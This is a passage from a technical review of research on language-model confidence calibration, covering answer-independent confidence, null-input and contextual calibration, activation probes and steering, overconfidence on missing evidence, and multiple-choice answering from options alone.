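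The main experiments on ConfTuner, CALIBER, CalibSFT and Gemma don't test this, because they never compare the same question with and without its evidence. Cacioli used a version of the trivia questions without their source documents, so it would have been easy to add the documents back and compare the results. The shuffled control in that study changed the training targets but not the questions. The ADVICE method addresses a different weakness by training a model's confidence to depend on its answer.

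SimpleQA is the closest these experiments come to a null input, since the models usually lack the fact they need. After CALIBER training, the smaller model's average confidence on it was still about 35%, although it got only 5% of the questions right.

Adding null inputs, such as questions with blank images, to the training data could supply the missing variation in evidence and examples of low confidence. The confidence targets would have to come from the model's measured accuracy on those inputs, which is often well above 0%.

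## Does the stated number depend on the answer it describes?

Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and states 90% confidence. A researcher can replace "Sydney" with "Canberra", keep the question the same and ask for the confidence again. If the number stays at 90%, it depends on the question and not on the answer. It might still help a user tell easy questions from hard ones, but it can't help them choose between the two cities.

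### Changing the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, call this failure answer-independence. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B the same question with different answers and measured the probability of each confidence rating the model could write next, such as the digits 0 to 9. They used up to 30 of the model's own answers for each trivia question and the four options for each multiple-choice question. For each pair of answers, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 if the sets are identical and 0.693 if no rating has a nonzero probability in both. Most values were close to zero, with a long tail of larger ones.

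A divergence near zero isn't always a fault. If both answers are wrong, a good judge should give them the same low rating, and with four options, three of the six possible pairs are two wrong answers. The divergence also treats the ratings as unordered labels, so a model that always writes 8 after one answer and 9 after another gets the maximum of 0.693. A model that writes only 9 or 0, with an 85% probability of 9 after one answer and 50% after another, has a divergence of only 0.07, although its average confidence differs by 35 points. That is below the 0.1 that Seo and colleagues treat as similar.

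Kim and Kang put a correct or wrong answer into a model's reply, as if the model had just written it, and let the model add only the probability. The correct answer got 5.6 points more confidence, on average, than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. It got more confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%, which amounts to 55% in favor of the correct answer if ties count half. When the models rated their own answers across all questions, the AUROC of their stated confidence averaged 0.70. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the pairs come only from questions that some model got wrong. But they suggest that much of the models' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones comes from telling easy questions from hard ones.

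The stated number depends partly on the answer. It averaged only 18% when the supplied answer belonged to a different question. It rose by 11 points when Kim and Kang replaced one accepted form of a correct trivia answer with the dataset's standard form. When a model had answered a question wrong, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the correct one, and 4 points more than another model's wrong answer. Stated confidence seems to depend on how plausible and familiar an answer looks, and only weakly on whether it is right.

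Ordinary calibration scores can miss this weakness. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their simulated forecaster knew each question's success rate but never saw the answer. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, slightly higher than B's in the running example.

### Training the number to depend on the answer

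Seo and colleagues' remedy, also called ADVICE, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. They started with 4,000 trivia questions, kept those the model answered correctly, and drew a wrong answer to each from the model's random samples. This left about 1,000 pairs each for Gemma and Llama and 2,000 for Mistral 7B. The training loss has four parts, which push the model to

- keep giving the correct answer
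- keep the divergence between its ratings of the two answers above 0.6
- be more confident in the right answer than in the wrong one, by as much as possible
- make its average confidences in the two answers add up to 1.

Suppose a model has 95% confidence in the right answer and 85% in the wrong one. The third part adds a penalty of 0.9, because the difference is 0.1 and the target is 1. The fourth adds 0.8, because the sum is 1.8. If the model moves to 90% and 10%, these penalties shrink to 0.2 and 0.

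The table shows the results on the trivia questions and on two sets that the training didn't use, MMLU (general knowledge) and LogiQA (logic).

| Model | Question set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trivia | 0.169 | 0.104 | 0.562 | 0.770 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 0.269 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LogiQA | 0.538 | 0.230 | 0.505 | 0.579 |
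| Mistral 7B | Trivia | 0.328 | 0.145 | 0.516 | 0.747 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 0.353 | 0.287 | 0.515 | 0.627 |
| Mistral 7B | LogiQA | 0.518 | 0.356 | 0.521 | 0.593 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Trivia | 0.219 | 0.062 | 0.527 | 0.774 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 0.210 | 0.056 | 0.501 | 0.659 |
| Gemma 2 9B | LogiQA | 0.391 | 0.119 | 0.509 | 0.578 |

Both scores improved in all nine cases. For Gemma and Llama, accuracy changed by three points at most, so better answers can't explain their gains. On LogiQA, AUROC stayed below 0.6, and the lower ECE there probably came mostly from lower confidence overall.

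Requiring the two confidences to add up to 1 fits the training pairs, where exactly half of the answers are right. But Llama gets about 75% of the trivia questions right, which may be why its ECE on those questions was lower (0.062) when Seo and colleagues left out the last two parts of the loss. On MMLU, leaving out those parts raised its ECE from 0.086 to 0.205.

To check that the trained models use the answer when they rate their confidence, Seo and colleagues replaced it with meaningless padding of the same length. Confidence stayed high before training but dropped towards the lowest ratings after it. The padding is a null input for the answer instead of the evidence, and the right confidence for it is debatable. If the model takes the request to mean "how likely are you to get this right?", high confidence is reasonable for Llama on trivia but not for Mistral on LogiQA, where it was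 right less than half the time.

Seo and colleagues conclude that answer-independence is a primary cause of overconfidence. Their comparison of their method, ADVICE, with ConfTuner, which trains on the Brier score without ADVICE's pairs, makes that less certain. They count 19 wins for ADVICE in 24 comparisons on MMLU and LogiQA, but their printed scores show only 16. For Gemma and Mistral, where both methods were trained on the same data, ConfTuner had the higher AUROC on all three datasets. ADVICE had the higher AUROC only for Llama, where Seo and colleagues used a published version of ConfTuner.

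In every pair, the right answer is also the one the model normally gives, and the wrong one is an atypical sample. A model could lower its loss just by learning to recognize its usual answer, which would make it confident in its usual mistakes.

### Confidence in incompatible answers

Stated confidence can also be checked without an answer key, by asking a model separately about claims that can't all be true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that has little information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. It might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. These add up to 120%, but the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true should total at most 100%. They attribute the excess to suggestibility, meaning that when a model has little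 information about a topic, seeing a claim in the prompt raises its confidence in that claim.

Their method, DINCO, has the model generate alternatives to its answer, asks about each one in a separate prompt, and divides by the total:

normalized confidence = confidence ÷ max(1, total confidence)

With only the two birth years, each gets 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 50%. If the model also gave 30% to 1985, the total would be 1.5 and the first two years would get 40% each. The maximum in the formula prevents confidences that total less than 1 from being scaled up, because the right answer may be missing from the list.

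Dividing by the total recovers the model's underlying belief only if suggestibility inflates confidence in all the related claims by the same factor. The alternatives must also exclude one another. If the list contained both "1990" and "June 1990", the total would count one possibility twice. DINCO uses a separate small language model to estimate which claims imply or contradict each other, and gives less weight to those that overlap. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin removed this step in a test on trivia questions, the ECE of the normalized confidence rose from 0.171 to 0.358.

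To test the suggestibility idea, researchers added up Qwen3 8B's confidence in ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The total tended to be higher when the model's own answer was wrong, though it was also near zero for many wrong answers.

DINCO's final number is the average of the normalized confidence and the share of sampled answers that agree. The two can conflict, since on 408 of the 1,000 questions the answer Qwen was most likely to write wasn't the one it rated highest. In the main tests, the starting confidence is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. The last row of the table uses stated numbers instead.

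| Method | Qwen3 8B, trivia: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| The same, normalized | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| DINCO with stated numbers | not tested | not tested | 0.161 | 0.605 |

Normalizing clearly helped, and agreement alone didn't match DINCO even with 100 samples per question. The version with stated numbers had a lower ECE than agreement between samples, but it was much worse at separating GPT-4.1's right answers from its wrong ones.

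DINCO doesn't help in two cases. If a model firmly believes a wrong answer, giving 95% to one wrong year and almost nothing to the others, the total is already close to 1 and normalizing barely changes the confidence. If a model gives 90% to every answer, normalizing an answer against five alternatives produces 17% for any question. DINCO therefore works only if the stated confidence depends at least a little on the answer.

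### Rewording the prompt

A confidence number should change when the answer's meaning changes, but not when someone rewords the instructions. Xia and colleagues measured both properties for ten kinds of confidence in 11 models. They scored robustness to rewording as 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". To measure sensitivity to meaning, they sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They then measured how much the confidence differed between the most common answer and the rarest one, beyond the variation among different wordings of the most common answer.

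Stated confidence scored 0.99 for robustness on science questions and 0.98 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, but only 0.03 and 0.07 for sensitivity. A number that hardly ever changes is automatically robust, so the high robustness scores mean little on their own. The probability of "True" was more sensitive, at 0.18 and 0.25, and still fairly robust. On PopQA, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.61.

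Sensitivity has a weakness too, because it ignores the direction of the change. In the simulation, a forecaster that stated 0% or 100% at random scored 0.18, which was also the score for the probability of "True" on science questions. Unlike the probability of "True", the random forecaster also gave different numbers to answers with the same meaning.

Xia and colleagues found that token-probability confidence was robust too, with scores of about 0.95. Kim and Kang, however, raised it dramatically just by changing the text in front of the answer. The prompts probably explain the difference. Xia and colleagues asked for a short answer and nothing else in all ten versions of their prompt. Kim and Kang got their lowest average with a bare question. A model might well start a full sentence after a bare question, so a one-word answer gets a low probability even if it is right.

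Their other results support this explanation. Instructing the models to give only a short guess, without asking for their confidence, produced most of the change. When the models chose a lettered option instead, the effect on AUROC was much smaller.

The prompt can determine whether stated confidence or token probability looks like the better signal. In Kim and Kang's 20 combinations of model and question set, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. Token-probability confidence in the same answers scored 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 in the prompt that had produced the answers. In eight of the 20 combinations, changing the prompt reversed which signal was better, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. A study that finds stated confidence superior may therefore have measured token probabilities in an unsuitable prompt. Kim and Kang recommend using the original prompt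 when a model scores its own answers. A threshold chosen in that setting may not work on answers from other sources, which tend to get lower token probabilities.

### Internal accuracy signals

A model's stated number could be poor because the model lacks better information or because it doesn't use the information it has. Researchers can look for such information in the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. One way is to fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations whose weights are chosen to predict, in this case, how often the model answers a question correctly.

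In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had models attempt each problem 50 times, with no mention of confidence. In a separate prompt, they asked the models only to rate their chance of solving each problem. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, one probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and another explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

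In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the result is less striking than it sounds. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each signal and found them about as far apart as random sets. The two signals therefore seem to have little structure in common, but they could still rise and fall together, just as taller people tend to weigh more even though height and weight are perpendicular axes on a chart.

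The models in this experiment also rated their chances before giving any answer, so the rating couldn't depend on an answer. When Miao and Ungar asked for a rating and a solution together, the activation directions associated with high confidence and high accuracy became opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. They say the reasoning contaminates the confidence signal. But their printed prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, and they take the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the change, though preparing to solve the problem might have.

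They then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated confidence. For each question, they added just enough of the confidence direction to the activations to bring the stated number close to the probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. This shows that the confidence direction controls the stated number. But the information about accuracy comes from a probe trained on graded answers, and a developer with such a probe could report its estimate directly.

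### Correctness or commitment?

Stated confidence may be a better guide to whether a model will commit to its answer than to whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model was shown its answer again and chose either to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or to reply "I don't know". The models gave their ratings without being told about this second step.

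Kumaran computed two AUROCs for the same ratings, one for predicting whether the model would commit and one for predicting whether it was right. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC for commitment was higher by an average of 0.16. In the four models that don't reason before answering, the average difference for token-probability confidence was 0.015.

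This difference alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness, because any number that a model uses to make a decision will predict that decision better than it predicts the truth. Suppose forecaster B in the running example commits to every answer it rates at 90% and withholds every answer it rates at 30%. Its confidence predicts commitment with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.81, a difference of 0.19, even though B is perfectly calibrated.

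Kumaran recognizes this problem and tries to rule it out by subtracting the part of stated confidence that token-probability confidence can predict. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). After the reverse subtraction, what remained of token-probability confidence predicted both commitment (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

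Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer, separate from the evidence for that answer. Mistaken self-assessment could produce the same pattern. A model that overestimates its accuracy on chess history will state high confidence in its answers on that subject and stand by them, whether or not they are right. Its stated confidence would still be an estimate of correctness, but a poor one. Under either explanation, high confidence is a better sign that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is true.

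The activations of Gemma 4 31B show when this readiness appears. Just after the model had answered, but before it saw the option to commit or abstain, a probe predicted which it would choose with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the two probes scored 0.68 and 0.53. So most of the signal forms after the model has read the question, and it can't be a simple judgement of how hard the question looks.

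### Does confidence cause abstention?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence causes its decision to abstain or only predicts it. They changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B as it answered multiple-choice questions with a fifth option to abstain. The model abstained 28% of the time without interference, 66.5% when they pushed the activations towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed them towards high confidence.

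This experiment used token-probability confidence, not stated confidence. The direction came from comparing questions where the best answer was far more probable than the option to abstain with questions where the margin was small. Moving along it therefore partly changed the tendency to abstain itself, and pushing towards a larger margin would reduce abstention almost by construction. The estimate that shifts in confidence account for 67% of the effect has the same problem, because it counts a lower probability of abstaining as part of the shift.

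They avoided this circularity with GPT-4o by measuring its confidence before it had the option to abstain. That confidence predicted later abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject did, though this is only a correlation. However, GPT-4o didn't follow explicit thresholds closely. When the prompt told it to answer if it was more than 46% sure, it still abstained about half the time when it was 80% confident.

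Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence improved predictions of when a model would abstain in all four models they tested, even though it was worse than token-probability confidence at identifying right answers. The later experiment on Gemma 4 provides causal evidence that this signal affects abstention. Kumaran took the direction associated with stated confidence, removed the part it shared with token-probability confidence, and shifted the model's activations along the remainder. Shifting them towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Shifting them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained to begin with.

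These results could mean either that the stated number is a poor estimate of correctness or that it expresses the model's readiness to commit to an answer. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by telling a model, before it rates an answer, that mistakes will have serious consequences. The number should fall if it expresses readiness to commit and stay the same if it estimates correctness.

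## What does a model answer when the text carries no information?

Seo and colleagues replaced a model's answer with meaningless padding to test whether its confidence depended on the answer. Researchers can do the same to the text that a question is about, such as a film review whose tone the model has to judge. The model still has to assign a probability to each label, and those probabilities show which labels it favours without evidence from the text.

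### Contextual calibration

The best-known use of such inputs is to correct a model's answers, not to test its confidence. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a few labelled examples followed by a new text to label. Reordering four example film reviews could change the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model was biased towards labels that were frequent among the examples or came near the end of the prompt, and towards words common in its training data. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative.

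To measure this bias, Zhao and colleagues put "N/A" where the review should be. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. They treat any departure from an even split as bias and divide it out:

corrected score of a label = probability with the real text ÷ probability with "N/A"

Suppose a real review gets 58% for "positive" and 42% for "negative". The corrected scores are 0.58 ÷ 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 ÷ 0.382 = 1.10. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they become 46% and 54%, so the answer changes to "negative". With two labels, the correction moves the cutoff for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. This can help a lot if the model ranks the reviews well but the original cutoff is in the wrong place. With one prompt, a cutoff of 68% would have made GPT-3 94% accurate.

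Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a hidden word. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. They call it contextual calibration, by analogy with zeroing a weighing scale, and note that it differs from statistical calibration.

The correction can make good probabilities worse when the labels aren't equally common, because an even split is then the wrong answer to an empty input. If 80% of the reviews in a collection are positive, a model that accounts for this should assign "N/A" an 80% probability of being positive. If a mildly negative review then halves the odds from 4:1 to 2:1, the model should assign it 67%. Dividing out the 80% would turn that correct answer into 33%.

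### Why "N/A" isn't neutral

The placeholder can also carry meaning. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that using "N/A" to correct the predictions of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, made them lean towards "positive" on sentiment tasks. Since the correction divides by the placeholder's probabilities, GPT-J must have given too much probability to "negative" when the input was "N/A". Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved the model's overall performance.

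Random words have to come from the right place, however. On a set of tweets that people had labelled as hateful or neutral, GPT-J had no preference when it read random English words. When the random words came from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" 95%, even though the two labels were almost equally common. Fei and colleagues measure this effect as

½ × sum over labels of |probability with random English words − probability with random words from the task|.

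For the tweets, that is about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. This means the topic's vocabulary pushes the model towards "hate" even when the words don't form a sentence. An "N/A" input can't reveal this because it contains none of that vocabulary.

Their own correction averages the model's probabilities over 20 samples of words from the task, each as long as an average text. On three sets of tweets, with no labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-J had a macro-F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts every label equally) of 56.0. The "N/A" correction lowered the score to 30.9, and their correction raised it to 65.9.

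Null inputs can also bias the answer when a task compares two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) examines a task in which the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match perfectly, and the model leans towards "yes". Random words also failed as a null input on this task, perhaps because the model responded to accidental connections between them.

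### Corrections without a placeholder

Zhou and colleagues therefore dropped the null input. They average the model's scores for each label over a batch of real, unlabelled texts and subtract that average from each text's scores. This captures the bias that real texts produce, but it has the same weakness as assuming an even split. If 90% of the batch really is positive, the average should lean towards "positive", and subtracting it will make the predictions worse.

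Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, get around this with a small set of questions whose answers they know. They pick about 100 questions, with each option right equally often, average the log-probability of each option over them, and subtract those averages on all the other questions. They tested the method on 12 freely downloadable models. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, they also compared it with the two older corrections:

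| Question set | Accuracy before | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (yes-or-no reading questions) | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| SNLI (comparing two sentences, three options) | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MMLU, social science (four options) | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

The "N/A" correction did best on SNLI. That task compares two sentences, so the problem that Zhou and colleagues found doesn't ruin the correction on every task of this kind. On MMLU, the model had hardly any bias to remove, because its answers were already spread almost evenly over the four letters. Contextual calibration made them far less even. Any preference the model had for a letter after "N/A" was absent after a real question. The instruction-tuned version of the same model lost only 1.0 point on MMLU.

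Bhatt and Ivanova also tested whether corrections measured in one setting worked in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. Only 22% of transfers between question sets succeeded, and only 10% of those between models or between prompts. A model therefore has no single default answer that researchers could measure once and reuse.

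An uncorrected model can ignore the text altogether. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on balanced sets of texts. Qwen3.5 9B labelled at least 97% of the texts "unsafe" when the choice was between "safe" and "unsafe". When the examples used "circle" and "square" as labels, all five models answered "circle" nearly every time. A model that always gives the same label is right half the time on a balanced set, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from a model that guesses at random.

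In 45 of 86 combinations of model and label words, the model gave mostly one label and scored near chance. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them. Batch calibration brought the two labels back into balance in all 45 but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the model's scores contained no information about the text once the bias was gone, so moving the cutoff could not restore accuracy.

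Researchers still use "N/A" as a baseline, for example in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026). *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to labels several tokens long. But as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, all corrections of this kind need a fixed list of labels. They don't apply when a chatbot answers in its own words.

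### Scrambled text

Researchers can also destroy a text's meaning instead of replacing the text. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) did this in nine ways, such as alphabetizing the words, reversing their order, or repeating one important word in place of the least important ones. Crowd workers judged 94% of the alphabetized sentences meaningless, compared with 8% of the originals. The researchers mainly tested RoBERTa, an older language model, which they had trained separately for each task.

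| Task | Same answer after alphabetizing | Confidence on original texts | Average confidence on scrambled texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI, three options) | 79.1% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP, two options) | 88.3% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2, two options) | 83.3% | 99.8% | 99.1% |

Words can still be evidence for a label when their order makes no sense. A review made up of "awful", "boring" and "plot" is probably negative in any order. Gupta and colleagues argue that a meaningless text has no right label, so a reliable model should choose at random, with a confidence of 33% for three labels or 50% for two. That target is too low given the evidence in the words, and their own results support this. Models trained only on shuffled sentences did almost as well on normal sentences as models trained on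 normal ones.

The published figures give a range for what the confidence should have been. RoBERTa was right on 94.0% of the original reviews and changed its answer on 16.7% of the alphabetized ones. Its accuracy on alphabetized reviews was therefore between 77%, if every change turned a right answer into a wrong one, and 89%, if the changes corrected as many mistakes as possible. The same calculation gives at most 91% for any of the transformations tested on reviews, so an average confidence of 99.1% was too high by at least eight points, but not by the 49 points that chance accuracy would imply.

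Scrambling may remove even less information for newer models. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a study of how language models read words with jumbled letters, cites earlier work in which GPT-4 read scrambled text almost perfectly. These tests are now mainly of historical interest, as early evidence that a model could assign almost full confidence to its answers about text that people found meaningless.

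### Documents without their evidence

A more realistic null input is an ordinary document with the decisive passage missing. Khan and T studied this in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (November 2026), using Laya, a small public decision encoder. Laya reads a question, a list of options and a text in one pass, and returns a probability for each option without generating any text. Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities.

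By default, Laya reads at most 512 tokens, including the question and the options. It drops the end of a longer text, and you can't tell from the probabilities that it has done so. To measure the effect, Khan and T hid 177 short texts in long documents filled with office notices about things like taxi receipts and cafeteria hours. Each text came with a question about sentiment, urgency, topic, hardware failure, the right department, or the risk of losing a customer. They varied where the text appeared and how much of the document the model could read.

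The researchers tested the released model and two versions they had trained further. They trained one on short texts only, and the other on those texts plus 761 copies of them embedded in up to 900 words of office notices.

| Version | Accuracy with the evidence | Confidence with the evidence | Accuracy without it | Confidence without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 38.5% | 57% | 26.4% | 57% |
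| Trained on short texts | 40.8% | 74% | 27.2% | 67% |
| Also trained on long documents | 68.4% | 87% | 27.2% | 82% |

The released model was no less confident when the evidence was out of reach. The version trained on long documents read them much better, but without the evidence its accuracy fell by 41 points and its confidence by only 5. That left it overconfident by 55 points, compared with 30 for the released model. This is probably because nearly all of its long training documents contained the decisive text within reach, so training did little to teach it what to do when that text was missing.

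Khan and T also gave the models documents that contained no evidence. With 800 tokens of office notices, average confidence was 57% for the released model, 67% for the version trained on short texts and 83% for the one trained on long documents. These values are almost the same as when the evidence was beyond the limit, as expected, because the model receives only filler in both cases.

The answers were concentrated on one option. To score them, the researchers used the labels of the texts that they had left out. These are the results for the released model:

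| Question | Accuracy of a random guess | Share of answers that were the model's favourite | Accuracy | Share of texts with the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (3 options) | 33% | 91% | 25% | 42% |
| Hardware failure (5 options) | 20% | 98% | 25% | 25% |
| Urgency (3 options) | 33% | 71% | 39% | 47% |
| Topic (12 options) | 8% | 74% | 3% | 17% |
| Department or customer loss (2 or 3 options) | about 41% | 92% | 42% | 49% |

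A model that always gives the same answer is right as often as that answer is the correct label. The released model was below chance on sentiment and topic and slightly above it on hardware failures and urgency, but these differences reflect the labels in the test, not skill. With another mix of texts, the same answers could have scored far higher or lower. Pooling the questions hides these differences. When the evidence was beyond the limit, overall accuracy was 26.4%, close to the 27.0% expected from random guessing. Always giving each question's most common label would have scored 35.6%.

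Below-chance accuracy also makes perfect calibration impossible for a model of this kind. With three options, the highest probability can't be lower than 33%, so a model whose most probable answer is right 25% of the time is overconfident by at least 8 percentage points. Giving each option equal probability would be best without information about which labels are common.

Discarding answers below 90% confidence would do little to protect a user from wrong ones. The version trained on long documents was at least 90% confident on 59% of the requests whose evidence it couldn't read, and 65% of those confident answers were wrong. When it could read the evidence, 18% of its answers above the threshold were wrong. A threshold that works on short test documents can therefore fail on longer ones.

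Khan and T used AUROC to measure how well low confidence identifies requests with missing evidence. The AUROC was 0.50 for the released model, 0.53 for the version trained on short texts and 0.55 for the version trained on long documents. The last figure is an average over very different results. On hardware failures, the version trained on long documents had an AUROC of 0.77, so its confidence was usually lower when the evidence was missing. On sentiment, its AUROC was 0.24, so it was usually more confident without the evidence.

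One possible reason is that the filler is itself evidence about tone. A notice about cafeteria hours is neutral, so a model that calls it neutral with high confidence is right about the notice and wrong only about the review, which it never saw. Khan and T suggest something similar, that the model judges the document as a whole and finds it unremarkable, but they didn't test this. Even if this explanation is correct, the answer is still wrong for users, who want to know about the review.

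Laya's software reports when it has cut a text. This flag is a better warning of lost evidence than confidence is. It appears whenever evidence has been lost, although in two-thirds of the flagged requests in this experiment, the cut removed none of the evidence.

The study has limits. A language model wrote the short texts and their labels, the long documents are artificial, each question had at most 36 texts, and the researchers trained each version only once. The results show that a decision encoder can be confident when the text carries no information, but not how often a chatbot, which can reply that the document doesn't contain the answer, would do the same.

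### Answering from the options alone

Researchers can run the opposite experiment on multiple-choice tests by removing the question and leaving the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four models, including Llama 2 70B, on three well-known tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct, by up to 33 percentage points. The highest accuracy was 58.5%, on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style.

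Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorized the test. If so, they should pick the right letter even when the options don't help, so the researchers showed them the question with four copies of the right answer, four blank options, or no options. Accuracy rose slightly above the baseline in only one case. This makes simple memorization unlikely, but the test wouldn't detect a model that had seen the questions with the options in another order.

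The second explanation was that some options look right on their own. The researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. A model scored 1/n if it accepted n options including the right one, 0 if it accepted only wrong ones, and 0.25 if it rejected them all. On science and general knowledge questions, this score was lower than the accuracy with all four options shown together. The models must therefore have gained something from comparing the options, for example by noticing that one number was even and the rest were odd.

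The third possible explanation was that the models inferred the missing question from the options. When asked to write the question and then answer it, they did about as well on these two tests as when they answered from the options alone. The researchers examined 43 science items for which Llama 2 had written an answerable question and picked the right option. In 42% of them, its question meant the same as the original.

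*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,000 questions from each of three tests. All of them scored well above chance when they saw only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Letting the models reason first helped significantly in 25 of 36 cases when they saw the question, but in only 15 when they saw only the options. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped little.

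### Flawed tests or legitimate inference?

One reading of these results is that the models exploit flaws in the tests. In one question about demonstrating a chemical reaction that gives off heat, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only these options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the question wrong, so its earlier success clearly came from a badly chosen set of options.

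The other reading is that the models use partial knowledge of the material. The researchers classified the strategies in 180 written reasoning traces on ARC, half of which ended in the right answer. Using shallow cues, such as choosing the "messiest" number, halved the odds of being right. When a model inferred the missing question, its guess matched the original in 83% of cases where it answered correctly and 9% where it answered wrongly. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%, but shallow cues made no clear difference.

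This is good evidence that inferring the question often works, but not that it accounts for most of the accuracy. The 83% covers only traces in which the model inferred a question, and a written trace may leave out what decided the answer. The researchers also can't rule out that the models had seen the tests during training, although none of the inferred questions matched an original word for word.

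*BenchMarker* (2026) tries to separate the two readings, flaws in the test and inference by the model, by having three models answer each question from its options alone and examining how they do it. Questions that models could answer this way were much easier for them in the normal test, while questions with an actual shortcut were, if anything, slightly harder. A high score from the options alone may therefore often mean that the question is easy rather than flawed. Each reading is probably right for some questions. HellaSwag is the strongest case for flaws in the test, and ARC is the strongest case for inference.

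Inferring an answer from the options can distort a test even when the inference is legitimate, because users rarely supply four options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 sets of questions and found that multiple-choice scores were a good guide to performance without options only if the models reasoned before seeing the options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the options of many questions and measures how far accuracy falls when the model can't see the text the questions are about. In the running example, accuracy falls from 90% to 30%, so two-thirds of the score depends on the evidence.

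To be calibrated, GPT-5 should average about 56% confidence when it sees only the options of the ARC questions, whether it chooses its answers by inference or by spotting the odd one out.

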